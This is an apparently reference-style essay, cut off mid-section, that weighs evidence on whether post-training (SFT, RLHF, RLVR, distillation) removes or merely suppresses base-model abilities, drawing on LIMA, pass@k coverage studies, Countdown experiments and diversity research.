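# Do the abilities lost in post-training undermine the superficial alignment hypothesis?

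## The hypothesis and the three kinds of loss held against it

The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a large language model gains nearly all of its knowledge and skill during pretraining, and that post-training only determines the manner in which it answers. During pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. During post-training, they train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

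Researchers have since compared post-trained models with the models they started from, and report that some abilities weaken during post-training. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on what its proponents claimed and on whether an ability that no longer shows up is lost or only hard to elicit.

### From base model to finished model

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining, which trains it to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions of the same kind, because both continuations occur on web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, attributes this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

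Their remedy began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training by imitation. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The next step was preference training, in which the contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

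In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers, so the scoring doesn't depend on human preferences. The reward is typically one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) contrasts this fixed check with human preferences, which are subjective and costly to collect. RLVR suits mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the answer.

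In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, their largest model scored 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. A drop at one stage therefore doesn't show that post-training as a whole lowered the score, and the result depends on which two models a researcher compares.

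### The LIMA paper

The hypothesis is older than that recipe. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model spreads its probability over many kinds of text, from encyclopaedia entries to forum quarrels. A subdistribution is part of that range, here the part that reads like a helpful assistant's writing. If alignment is mostly a matter of style, the paper argues, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

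To test this, the team fine-tuned LLaMa, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning or preference data. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also generally beat the same base model when the team fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples.

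Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their hypothesis. The headline figures make LIMA look somewhat better than it was, because they add ties to wins. Against GPT-4, LIMA won 18% of comparisons and lost 57%, according to a forum critique, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*. The critique also objects that the LIMA paper contains no standard benchmark tests. This is the more serious complaint, since a preference between two answers is a poor measure of ability.

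Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that preference judgments can be a poor guide to accuracy. They trained one copy of a small Llama 3 model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. On a test of grade-school mathematics, the LIMA-style model got 14.7% right and the mathematics model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers, it preferred the LIMA-style model's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24%. LIMA's main judges were people, who might have done better, but the LIMA paper gives no accuracy scores to check their judgments against.

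Some of the smaller experiments in *LIMA* are more persuasive. The first version of the model, whose training set had no multi-turn conversations, lost track of the conversation in 6 of 10 test dialogues. After the team added 30 dialogues to the training set, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to have taught a model to converse from nothing. In another experiment, training a smaller model on up to sixteen times as much data from a single source did not raise the grades ChatGPT gave its answers.

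Zhou and colleagues did not ask whether LIMA could still do everything LLaMa could. They came closest in an appendix, where they tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on held-out Stack Exchange posts. As training went on, the model's answers improved even as its perplexity rose. They treated this as a practical nuisance because it forced them to choose the final version of the model by hand.

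The team collected the rival models' answers in April 2023, and by "alignment" they meant instruction tuning and RLHF. They did not discuss RLVR, so applying the hypothesis to it extends their claim.

### Three claims in one sentence

Arguments about the hypothesis often go wrong because some people defend one part of it while others attack a different part. Zhou and colleagues state the hypothesis in a single sentence, but this reference divides it into three claims to keep those parts separate.

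The *origin claim* is that abilities come from pretraining. The *selection claim* is that post-training selects among behaviours the base model already has. The *retention claim* is that the unselected behaviours remain in the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

The original wording includes the origin claim, hedged with "almost entirely", and the selection claim, restricted to formats. It does not include the retention claim, but readers understandably add it. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues write of learning a style in order "to expose the knowledge and capabilities that were already acquired", and what is exposed is usually still there afterwards. Selecting something, in the everyday sense, also leaves the other options intact. But fine-tuning selects by changing the same weights that hold everything else the model knows, and the definition does not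 guarantee that the rest survives.

Raghavendra and colleagues had already divided the hypothesis differently. They read it as claiming that a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining, that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples saturates performance on a task. Their version doesn't include retention either, and their objections concern abilities that models gain. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared within 100 training examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added more. Those results challenge the origin and selection claims but don't test the retention claim.

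Evidence of loss has almost the opposite effect. It barely affects the origin claim, since a woman who has forgotten her school Latin still learned it at school. It directly challenges the retention claim if the ability is really gone. Its effect on the selection claim depends on what the model has lost. If post-training selects a format, we would expect the model to stop producing some styles of answer. But selecting a format would not explain the loss of a fact, such as the date of a minor battle.

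### What has gone missing, and how researchers measure it

Critics point to three kinds of loss. Post-trained models can lose coverage, solving fewer distinct problems over many attempts than their base models do. They can lose output diversity, so their answers to the same prompt are more alike. They can also lose long-tail knowledge, recalling fewer of the facts that appear rarely in the pretraining data.

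Coverage rests on a statistic called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a particular problem on any one attempt. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supply convenient numbers. They print three programming problems on which their model Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Putting those rates into the formula gives:

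| Problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Unscramble an encoded string | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The string problem contributes almost nothing to the average at one attempt but a good deal at 100 attempts. Suppose further training raised the success rates on the two list problems to 0.99 and 0.60 and cut the rate on the string problem to zero. The average would rise from 0.36 to 0.53 at one attempt but fall from 0.80 to 0.67 at 100 attempts. A model can therefore become more reliable and lose coverage in the same training run.

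In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimated pass@k from 200 samples per problem. They counted the correct samples and calculated the probability that a random k of the 200 would include at least one of them. They warn against putting the observed success rate into the formula above, because that gives a biased estimate. With one correct sample in 200, their method gives a pass@100 of 0.50, while using the observed rate gives 0.39.

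The term "coverage" comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, and means the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Coverage has since become the usual stand-in for the limit of what a model can do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses it to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calls pass@256, which is coverage with 256 samples, an "empirical proxy" for the boundary of a model's reasoning capacity.

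Coverage is a proxy because it assumes a perfect marker who picks the one good answer out of the pile, and most users have no such marker. In *Large Language Monkeys*, common ways of choosing an answer without one, such as majority voting, stopped improving after several hundred samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers the phrase "success rate" because "coverage" implies that each problem is either solved or not. But the string problem in the table has a success rate of 0.005, so whether a model "can" solve it depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

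Output diversity is a looser notion, meaning how much a model's responses to the same request vary. If a hundred requests for a short poem about the sea all produce poems about a lighthouse, diversity is low, however good the poems are. Diversity is related to coverage because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model depart more often from its most probable next token, and Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given one attempt and 0.8 when given 100. But diversity doesn't measure correctness, so a model that guesses wildly is diverse even if it solves nothing.

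Long-tail knowledge is knowledge of facts that appear rarely in the training text, such as the birthplace of an obscure provincial official. There is no agreed cutoff for how rare a fact must be, so any figure for how much of this knowledge is lost depends partly on which questions the researcher chose.

### Removal and suppression

All these measurements record what a model does, whereas the retention claim concerns what is still in the weights. A model can retain an ability that it doesn't show. A loss is a *suppression* if prompting, resampling or brief further training reverses it, and a *removal* if no small intervention on the post-trained model does.

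*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an unusually clear case of suppression. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, and put it before each input to the model. With the prompt, small models generally did worse on language and coding tests, while large ones did about as well as before. The prompt didn't change the weights, so the small models cannot have lost anything from them, and their scores recovered when the prompt was removed.

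Removal is much harder to establish than suppression, because it means that no small intervention would restore the ability, and a researcher can try only some of the possible interventions. One success proves suppression, but failures rule out only the interventions that were tried. Sampling has the same weakness. If a model fails a problem 200 times out of 200, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, and at that rate a few hundred more attempts would probably produce a solution.

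The choice of prompt matters at least as much. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the original GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT did. Someone who tested GPT-3 only with plain instructions would have wrongly concluded that it lacked these skills. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) face the same asymmetry in a formal setting in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They can show that a short program is enough to elicit an ability, but they cannot compute the length of the shortest one. A claim that an ability was removed is therefore best read as a claim that nobody has elicited it yet, given how thoroughly they searched.

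The alignment tax here means the ability a model loses as a side effect of being aligned. The phrase originally covered any extra burden of making an AI system safe, including delay and expense. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to InstructGPT's falling scores on several public tests of question answering and translation. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls this narrower kind a performance tax, meaning a drop in some capability relative to the unaligned baseline. A lower score counts as a tax whether the model has lost the ability or only needs a better prompt to show it. Askell and colleagues also used the word for the effect of their prompt, which anyone could undo by deleting the prompt.

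## The case that lost abilities refute the hypothesis

If post-training only chose a format, it would leave the base model's other behaviour intact, and a user could get that behaviour back by rewording the prompt or drawing more samples. Researchers have tried this with post-trained models, but the models still failed to solve some problems that earlier versions could. On this argument, post-training must have changed more than the format.

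No published critic seems to argue outright that lost abilities refute the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues argue from what models gain in post-training, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who review the dispute, describe critics who point to the amount of fine-tuning that many tasks need. Anyone making the argument from loss has to piece it together from experiments on a different question, namely whether reinforcement learning teaches a base model anything new.

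### Coverage before and after RLVR

The main evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They took models that other groups had trained with RLVR and compared each one with the model it started from. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students.

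The experiments also covered two code models and a vision model. These were trained from models that had already been through instruction tuning or similar training, so only the mathematics results compare a true base model with a post-trained one.

Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens. They set the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95, so the model chose each token from only the most probable ones that together held 95% of the probability. They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest, AIME 2024 and AMC23.

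With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models did better, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, RLVR models that led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 eventually fell behind. The code and vision results followed the same pattern.

On Minerva, RLVR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate to nearly 1 on many problems and left fewer at rates such as 0.1 or 0.2. But it also increased the number of problems the model never solved, which accounts for the lost coverage. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports a related effect, in which a loss of variety on problems the model has solved spreads to problems it hasn't.

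Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a competition-level set called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others. All figures are percentages:

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
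| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The paper's main text reports that training pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5, which leaves out the larger jump in the first 150 steps. Pass@256 fell much less, by about 58 of the 2,000 training problems and 43 of the 821 held-out ones. Most of that fall came after step 150, when the model lost 4.4 points of pass@256 on held-out problems while gaining 3.2 points of pass@1.

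Yue and colleagues' runs don't support their claim that base models overtake RLVR models on every benchmark. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model on held-out pass@256. All six exceeded it on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark, though by no more than 1.2 points. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested RLVR models from the same family Yue and colleagues used, and found that RLVR barely changed average pass@64 over six benchmarks. It went from 75.4% to 76.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and stayed at 77.4% for the 14-billion one.

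Independent evidence supports the direction of the effect. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that more individual questions lost a verified solution after RLVR than gained one. The loss seems real, but it is modest and depends on how long training runs and how many samples the researcher draws.

### Trying to get the lost problems back

Coverage could fall under one setting because an ability is suppressed rather than lost, so the argument holds only if the fall persists when the user changes the setting.

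Yue and colleagues tested whether the RLVR model was simply repeating itself. They measured its entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the RLVR model's entropy on AMC23 from 0.22 to 0.47, roughly the base model's level. The RLVR model then solved slightly more problems at large k than before, but still fewer than the base model. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

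This is the paper's best evidence for the argument, but the test can miss answers that the model is able to produce. Suppose that after training a model gives one opening step a probability of 97% and another 3%. Sampling with a top-p of 0.95 discards the second step, so it never appears, however many samples are drawn. Raising the temperature to 0.9 doesn't help, because the second step still has a probability of only about 2% and is still cut off. Yue and colleagues describe changing only the temperature, so their RLVR model may have been able to produce more than the test showed.

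Other changes to the training helped little. When Yue and colleagues sampled 32 answers per training problem instead of 8, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. When they penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, pass@128 was much lower, though one might expect such a penalty to protect coverage.

Zhou and Li made a more thorough attempt with Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could tell which ones a model had stopped finding. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model with RLVR and compared its checkpoints at steps 50 and 275. Pass@1 rose from 5% to 29% while pass@256 fell from 60% to 39%, and the decline in pass@256 persisted when they varied the temperature and the top-p cut-off. At step 275, the model failed to solve 33 of the problems it had solved at step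 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

Asking the model for a different method only raised the share of valid solutions it found from 11.1% to 12.5%, and raising the temperature to 1.0 brought it to 12.7%. Similarly, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in Olmo 3 models to their weights rather than to their habit of writing out reasoning before an answer.

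But Zhou and Li inserted the first number and operator of a valid solution, such as "4 ×", in the middle of the model's failed attempts at the lost problems. The model then completed a valid solution of that kind 17.6% of the time. The loss had looked permanent after 2,048 samples, but it was mostly suppression, since the model could still do the arithmetic and had stopped producing that opening. Although this hint gives away part of the answer, four numbers and four operators allow only 16 possible openings, so a user could try them all.

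Countdown is also a weak example of a base model's abilities being lost. The original base model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format and solved only 23% of the problems in 256 attempts. The late RLVR model performed worse than it had at step 50, but still better than the base model.

### Losses during supervised fine-tuning

Coverage can fall before any reinforcement learning begins. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, on 30,000 reworded mathematics problems with solutions, going through the data ten times. Pass@1 kept improving throughout, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined. Later reinforcement learning raised pass@1 again but did not reverse the decline. They write in the abstract of their workshop paper, *Assessing Diversity Collapse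 in Reasoning* (2025), that pass@k "fails to recover with reinforcement learning or self-improvement".

Their explanation turns on how unevenly a model's successes fall across problems. Take two models that each average 50% on a single attempt. One has an even chance on every problem, and the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With ten attempts the first solves 99.9% of the problems and the second still solves 50%. Dang and colleagues express this as an upper limit on pass@k. If ρ is the success rate on a problem, then

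average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ]^(k/2)

Fine-tuning lowers the first term in the brackets because the model makes fewer mistakes on average, but raises the second term because the model increasingly settles on one answer to each problem, right or wrong. The limit is loose, since it allows the second model in the example 96.9%, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

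Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to reversing this. Dang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with several equally good strategies, that a standard algorithm either settles on one of them or, if it is penalized for departing from the starting model, keeps them in their original proportions. A neglected strategy doesn't regain share from the others in either case.

They found that averaging the final model's weights with those of an early fine-tuning checkpoint almost completely restored pass@k and also improved pass@1. Sampling at temperatures up to 1.6 never did as well. This fits the argument from loss, since recovering the performance took a change to the weights. But it doesn't show that the final model had lost the ability altogether. Dang and colleagues calculated that Gemma would reach 83% on GSM8K with four attempts if those attempts were its four most probable distinct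 answers, compared with 67% under ordinary sampling. So many correct answers were still in the model's distribution, and ordinary sampling was wasting attempts on duplicates.

Their baseline was an early stage of fine-tuning, so these results don't show a loss relative to the base model. The decline also depends on the recipe. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 114,000 general reasoning examples, pass@k still grew, but more slowly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reproduces the decline on GSM8K when reinforcement learning follows SFT, with pass@1 rising and pass@32 dropping. But applying reinforcement learning directly to the same pretraining checkpoint raised both measures. Zhou and Li found that pass@64 for Olmo 3 7B rose during post-training, from 78.1% after SFT to 78.4% after DPO and 82.8% after RLVR.

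One confirmed case of post-training removing an ability would refute the claim that it never destroys any. But a critic who says that post-training generally destroys abilities has to explain why some recipes increase coverage.

### Lucky guesses

The best-known objection to this argument is that a base model given a thousand attempts may reach the right answer by luck. If so, it never had the ability that RLVR supposedly removed. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives the same warning about tasks with few possible answers.

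AIME is especially vulnerable to lucky guesses because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 1,000, and so would "solve" 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%, of the problems at k = 1,024. Language models don't guess evenly, but a base model's high score at that k is still weak evidence that it can reach the answers by reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read by hand the solutions to the hardest problems, those a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. At least one solution was sound for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RLVR model's. For AIME, they first removed the problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model then had sound reasoning for 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the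 RLVR model had sound reasoning for 4 of 6.

These checks show that the base model's rare successes aren't all luck. But the difference is only one problem on each benchmark, so the checks are too small to show that the base model would still lead if its lucky successes were excluded. The standard of checking also seems uneven. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as correct. One is sound, but the other, to a problem about 900 residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and sweets, reaches the correct answer of 73 through two errors that cancel. In its final attempt, the model gives the total number of items as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

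Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@K. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They use the same estimator as for pass@k but count a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If D of G samples meet that standard, then

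CoT-pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to an RLVR model trained from it, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested on AIME 2024. Under ordinary pass@K, Wen and colleagues saw the base model catch up as before. Under CoT-pass@K, the RLVR model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024.

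This badly weakens the evidence from AIME, but it weakens the evidence from other benchmarks less. On MATH-500 and AMC23, RLVR made little difference under the new measure because the base model soon found sound solutions to most problems. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues found the 9-point gap, the RLVR model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's physics problems and free-form answers, which differ from the integer-answer mathematics in the model's training. Free-form answers are also harder to guess than integers.

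The grading is another reason for caution. Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts themselves. They required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that reached a correct answer but skipped steps could fail.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why RLVR should improve reasoning when the checker looks only at answers. Their analysis concerns GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let p be the chance that the model reasons correctly, α the chance that correct reasoning gives a correct answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average advantage of a correctly reasoned answer, meaning its score relative to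 the group, is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is larger than β, so training should make correct reasoning more common. But the result concerns correct reasoning as a whole. If a problem has two sound solutions, p can rise while one of them disappears. It also covers only the training problems, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

The lucky-guess objection is weakest for code, where a program must pass a set of unit tests and guessing almost never works. Yue and colleagues found that the curves cross for code too, although their code models did not start as base models. Pass@k can also understate what is lost, because a model can lose ways of solving a problem without losing coverage. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) describes two post-training methods that moved three measures of diversity in opposite directions while pass@k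 at larger k barely changed.

### Evidence for the origin claim in the same paper

Yue and colleagues' paper supplies most of the evidence for loss, but it also supports the first part of the hypothesis. In its AIME 2024 results for 7-billion-parameter models, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a stretch of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 problems and the RLVR model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

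The reverse result would better support the claim that RLVR teaches new abilities. These lists suggest that RLVR mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve and, in doing so, made it unable to solve a few others. GRPO's scoring helps explain why. If every answer in a group fails, they all receive the same score, which gives the algorithm no basis for favoring any of them, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

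Yue and colleagues go further and claim that every reasoning path the RLVR model uses was already present in the base model. As evidence, they chose two AIME problems at random, drew 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the RLVR model, and used perplexity to measure how well the base model predicted them. The base model predicted the RLVR model's answers about as well as the more predictable of its own.

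Two problems are far too few to support such a sweeping claim. Perplexity can also hide an unlikely step, because it averages over every token in an answer. Suppose the base model gives one decisive token a probability of one in a million in an answer of 1,000 tokens, about the length of those the paper prints. The answer's perplexity is only 1.4% higher than if that token had been certain. An answer can therefore have low perplexity even if it depends on an idea that the base model would almost never have produced.

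The test is also the reverse of the one the argument from loss needs. It checks whether the base model could have written the RLVR model's answers, which is evidence about where the RLVR model's abilities came from. To find out whether the RLVR model retained the base model's abilities, one would have to take the base model's correct answers to the lost problems and measure how probable they are under the RLVR model.

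The overlap in solved problems is the better evidence, but it is also limited. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can raise pass@128 above the base model's level, but only when pretraining has not covered the task heavily and the training problems lie at the edge of what the model can do. Competition mathematics meets the first condition poorly, since models see a great deal of it in pretraining. The near-subset that Yue and colleagues found is therefore expected on their benchmarks and may not hold for less familiar tasks.

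### Distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate the output of another, usually stronger, model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the reasoning of its R1 model. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed clearly above the base model's throughout.

This result is a problem for the selection claim. Distillation of this kind is supervised fine-tuning, and therefore post-training. If the distilled model solves problems that the base model doesn't solve in any practical number of attempts, post-training has done more than choose among existing behaviours. The result is also a problem for the origin claim, because the new abilities came from the fine-tuning data. One comparison with a limited number of samples isn't conclusive, since the base model might have solved the same problems with more attempts. But the paper tested RLVR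 in the same way, and the contrast between the two methods is hard to dismiss.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* suggests that a little teaching may be enough for reinforcement learning to expand the range of problems a model can solve. The researchers looked for problems at the edge of the model's coverage and gave it a teacher's guidance on a small number of them. Once some of the model's attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning could reinforce them, and pass@256 improved more consistently than under ordinary RLVR.

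A defender can reply that the LIMA paper was about alignment with 1,000 examples, and that copying a stronger model's reasoning is closer to further pretraining. This is a reasonable reading of the paper, but it limits the hypothesis to post-training that teaches a model nothing new, which risks making it true by definition.

### What the argument reaches

The losses do not contradict the claim that a model's abilities originate in pretraining, and the starting model had already shown almost all the abilities that survived RLVR. The distillation result does challenge that claim, but it involves a model gaining an ability rather than losing one.

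The losses count against the retention claim, at least as most users would understand it. After some kinds of post-training, a model can no longer solve some problems it could solve before, and changing the prompt or raising the temperature doesn't reliably bring those abilities back. But the Countdown experiment shows how easy it is to think an ability has been removed when it has only been suppressed.

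The lost abilities also count somewhat against the selection claim, because that claim is about formats. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt and asked for the same kind of answer, yet the RLVR model failed on four AIME problems that the base model had solved. That is hard to describe as a difference in format. A defender could still say that RLVR selects among solution methods, but that goes beyond the LIMA paper's wording. The argument therefore counts mainly against the retention claim, which readers added to the hypothesis.

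## The case that narrowing is what selecting looks like

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept most of the evidence of loss and argue that it supports their view. A language model divides a fixed total of probability among all possible responses to a prompt, so training that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely. If post-training teaches a model which subdistribution of formats to use, as Zhou and colleagues proposed, responses outside that subdistribution should become rarer and the model's output should become less varied.

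*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents much the same picture, which it calls the elicitation interpretation, in which post-training amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. The book cites a model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after its developers changed little except the post-training. It still calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, on the grounds that post-training affects much more than style. The defence therefore works best if "selection" covers ways of solving a problem as well as ways of phrasing an answer.

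### How few tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to observe the selection directly. They asked aligned models 1,000 questions, always taking the most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the aligned model's token. On average, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

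The tokens that shifted most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of refusals. Factual words, such as the name of a dog breed, were usually the base model's top prediction too. The differences between the models also shrank as an answer went on, so a suitable opening seemed to account for much of the tuned model's behaviour.

The team then tried to supply that opening without training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style before the user's question. On the team's own test of 1,000 instructions, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat the versions their developers had fine-tuned.

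This was good evidence in 2023 that a base model could already produce much of an assistant's behaviour. But comparing how the two models rank tokens can't detect narrowing. Suppose the base model gives its first choice a probability of 60% at each of ten positions, and the aligned model gives the same tokens 99%. No token counts as changed, because the ranking is the same at every position. Yet the base model writes that exact passage 0.6% of the time and the aligned model writes it 90% of the time, so almost all the variety is gone.

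### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied the loss of variety itself. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA data, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" They drew five answers to each question from Llama 2 7B and five from its chat version. To measure how similar the answers were, they divided the number of word stems two answers shared by the number that appeared in either.

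The chat model's answers were more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the disputed questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. But they were also about eleven times as long on the disputed questions and nearly four times as long on the open-ended ones. GPT-4 rated them much more helpful, at 4.78 out of 5 on the disputed questions, up from 2.21.

Lake and colleagues then looked for useful information that the chat model had left out. They compared each chat answer with five answers from the base model, and asked GPT-4 how fully the chat answer covered each base answer and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers that contained information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, such as a block of data in a computer format. The helpful base answers mostly overlapped with the chat answer.

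On disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, and its answer varied between samples. The chat model usually presented both sides, and did so consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where variety appears across many answers, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. They conclude that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from dropping poor answers and combining the good ones.

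For advice and opinion, this account convincingly explains much of the change, though it depends on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness. GPT-4 might give a terse base-model answer a low mark for being terse, and an unusual point in that answer would then not count as useful information lost. The account also applies poorly to coverage, because a chat model can fit five views of a disputed question into one answer, whereas writing out one solution to a mathematics problem leaves out the other four.

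In the second half of the study, Lake and colleagues tested whether the base model could produce the chat model's answers. They reasoned that if a prompt can consistently evoke an ability, the model has it. They began with URIAL's examples, replaced the human-written answers with the chat model's, and then chose examples that resembled the question being asked. Finally, they added GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to that question.

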